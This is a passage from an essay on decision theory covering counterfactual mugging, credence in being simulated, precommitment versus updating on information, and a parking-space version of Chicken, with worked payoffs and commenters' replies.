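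Soares also describes two people he knows who are unreliable, can't keep a job, and blame bad luck. He thinks both would benefit from becoming trustworthy, since neither can seem reliable while being unreliable. This is good advice, but an agent that updates can accept it too, because these people will meet other employers. Soares acknowledges that people often explain honour and concern for reputation by repeated dealings, and adds that these values still help in one-time encounters. A person who already has them may do well when someone predicts their behaviour, without having to choose between the prior and the posterior.

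### Whether one might be somebody's simulation

An agent that follows CDT with thirding needs only about a 1% credence in being Omega's simulation to have a reason to pay. It might therefore seem that everyone making ordinary decisions should take into account that they could be a simulation.

A 1% credence that the whole world is a simulation is not enough to justify paying, because the simulator must also be trying to find out how the agent responds to this particular request, and must reward the real person if the simulation pays. If a historian is simulating our century out of curiosity, nobody gets a reward when the agent pays a stranger $100. Some simulators might also reward refusal, as No-mega does. Let q be the credence in being a simulation run by someone who rewards payment, and v the credence in being one run by someone who rewards refusal. If both offer $10,000, paying is better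 only if (q − v) × $10,000 exceeds roughly $100.

The agent learns from Omega's announcement which act earns the reward. Ordinary decisions usually come with no such announcement, so there is usually no reason to think q is larger than v. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* took this view of Omega and No-mega. The commenter didn't expect to meet either but couldn't rule out fallible human versions of both, so declined to commit to either policy.

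The human forecasters we meet give us even less reason to think we are simulations. When Bob wonders whether his friend will repay him, he may remember the friend's face and a few past favours. His thought doesn't contain a street, a losing ticket with a serial number, or a person who can examine them. A friend who can see the street and read the ticket can therefore be confident of being outside Bob's head. Bob's forecast may still give the friend a policy reason to repay, but that reason comes from the prior rule, not from doubt about who is real.

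### Keeping a policy and using what one learns

The 2026 proposal bases FDT's advice on cooperation with one's past self, which gives people a practical way to adopt the prior rule. A person resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, much as people tell themselves in the evening to get up early. Someone who then repays the cold stranger can say they are cooperating with their earlier self, without having to claim that repaying is best for them now.

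Like any precommitment, the resolution can influence only future forecasts. It also works only for someone who can keep resolutions, because a forecaster who can read people will notice if that person is likely to break it. And loyalty to an earlier self is no guide to what to do when that self was badly mistaken about who would be making forecasts.

Soto's post concerns this last difficulty. Its main subject is bargaining between highly capable AI systems, but its example, the game of Chicken, is familiar from human disputes. Suppose two neighbours want the same parking space. If one insists and the other gives way, they get 3 and 1. If both give way, they take turns and get 2 each. If both insist, they get nothing. (Soto's example has no numbers.)

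A neighbour who waits to see what the other does, and gives way to anyone who insists, never ends up with nothing, but the other neighbour can take advantage of this by insisting. She could instead resolve in advance to insist whatever happens. Let k be her credence that the other neighbour has already made the same resolution, and suppose that otherwise he will give way if she insists and take turns if she doesn't. Resolving to insist is worth 3(1 − k), and staying flexible is worth k + 2(1 − k), or 2 − k, so resolving is better when k is below ½. If both neighbours start with a credence below ½, both resolve to insist and both get nothing.

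If one of them had first found out more and acted on it, they would have avoided this result. Soto concludes that agents face a basic trade-off between using information and having a policy that others can't exploit. Many policies lie between always updating and never updating, but an agent that fixes any of them in advance gives up some chance to respond to what it learns. Learning everything and then deciding which information to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. Soto therefore doesn't expect any simple rule about when to update to work for every prior.

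Yudkowsky objected in the comments to the idea that agents who follow the prior rule are afraid of information. For such an agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to new information in the way its past self would want, so it never needs to remain ignorant. Alice can look at her card as often as she likes, because her policy is already to hide it. He thinks information can harm an agent because updating sets the agent against its past self and its counterparts in other branches.

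Soto agreed that an agent can learn without giving up its policy, and said the post had exaggerated the fear of information for a general audience. The trade-off is about whether to let a future act depend on a piece of information. An agent has to decide this using its prior, and it may decide wrongly. The neighbour who has resolved to insist can watch the other driver approach and still cause a deadlock, because she decided beforehand not to act on what she saw.

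As a compromise, a commenter suggested updating on the results of one's own thinking but not on observations. An agent that did this would have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and could still cooperate in the more common problems that involve forecasts. Soto replied that others might not follow the same rule, and could gain by making commitments before they had thought much. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind in return for a simpler rule.

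Another commenter proposed a response to people who commit themselves to insisting. The neighbour first offers to take turns. If the other driver has already resolved to insist, she insists too, but only often enough that he does worse than he would by taking turns. With these payoffs, he gets 2 from taking turns and an average of 3 × (1 − x) if she insists with probability x, so x has to be just over ⅓. When she faces such a driver, she loses about a third of a point on average by resisting. Soto asked why she should do this after learning that he will insist, unless she values fairness for its own sake.

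Her reason for a policy of resisting is that it may deter people from trying to bully her, but this requires them to predict her response. Suppose the other driver has probability r of correctly predicting whether she would resist, and insists only if he predicts she wouldn't. Calculated with the prior, resisting is worth about 2r + ⅔(1 − r) and giving way is worth r + 2(1 − r), so resisting is the better policy if r is above about 0.57. If r is lower, she should let him have the space as soon as she sees that he won't give way.
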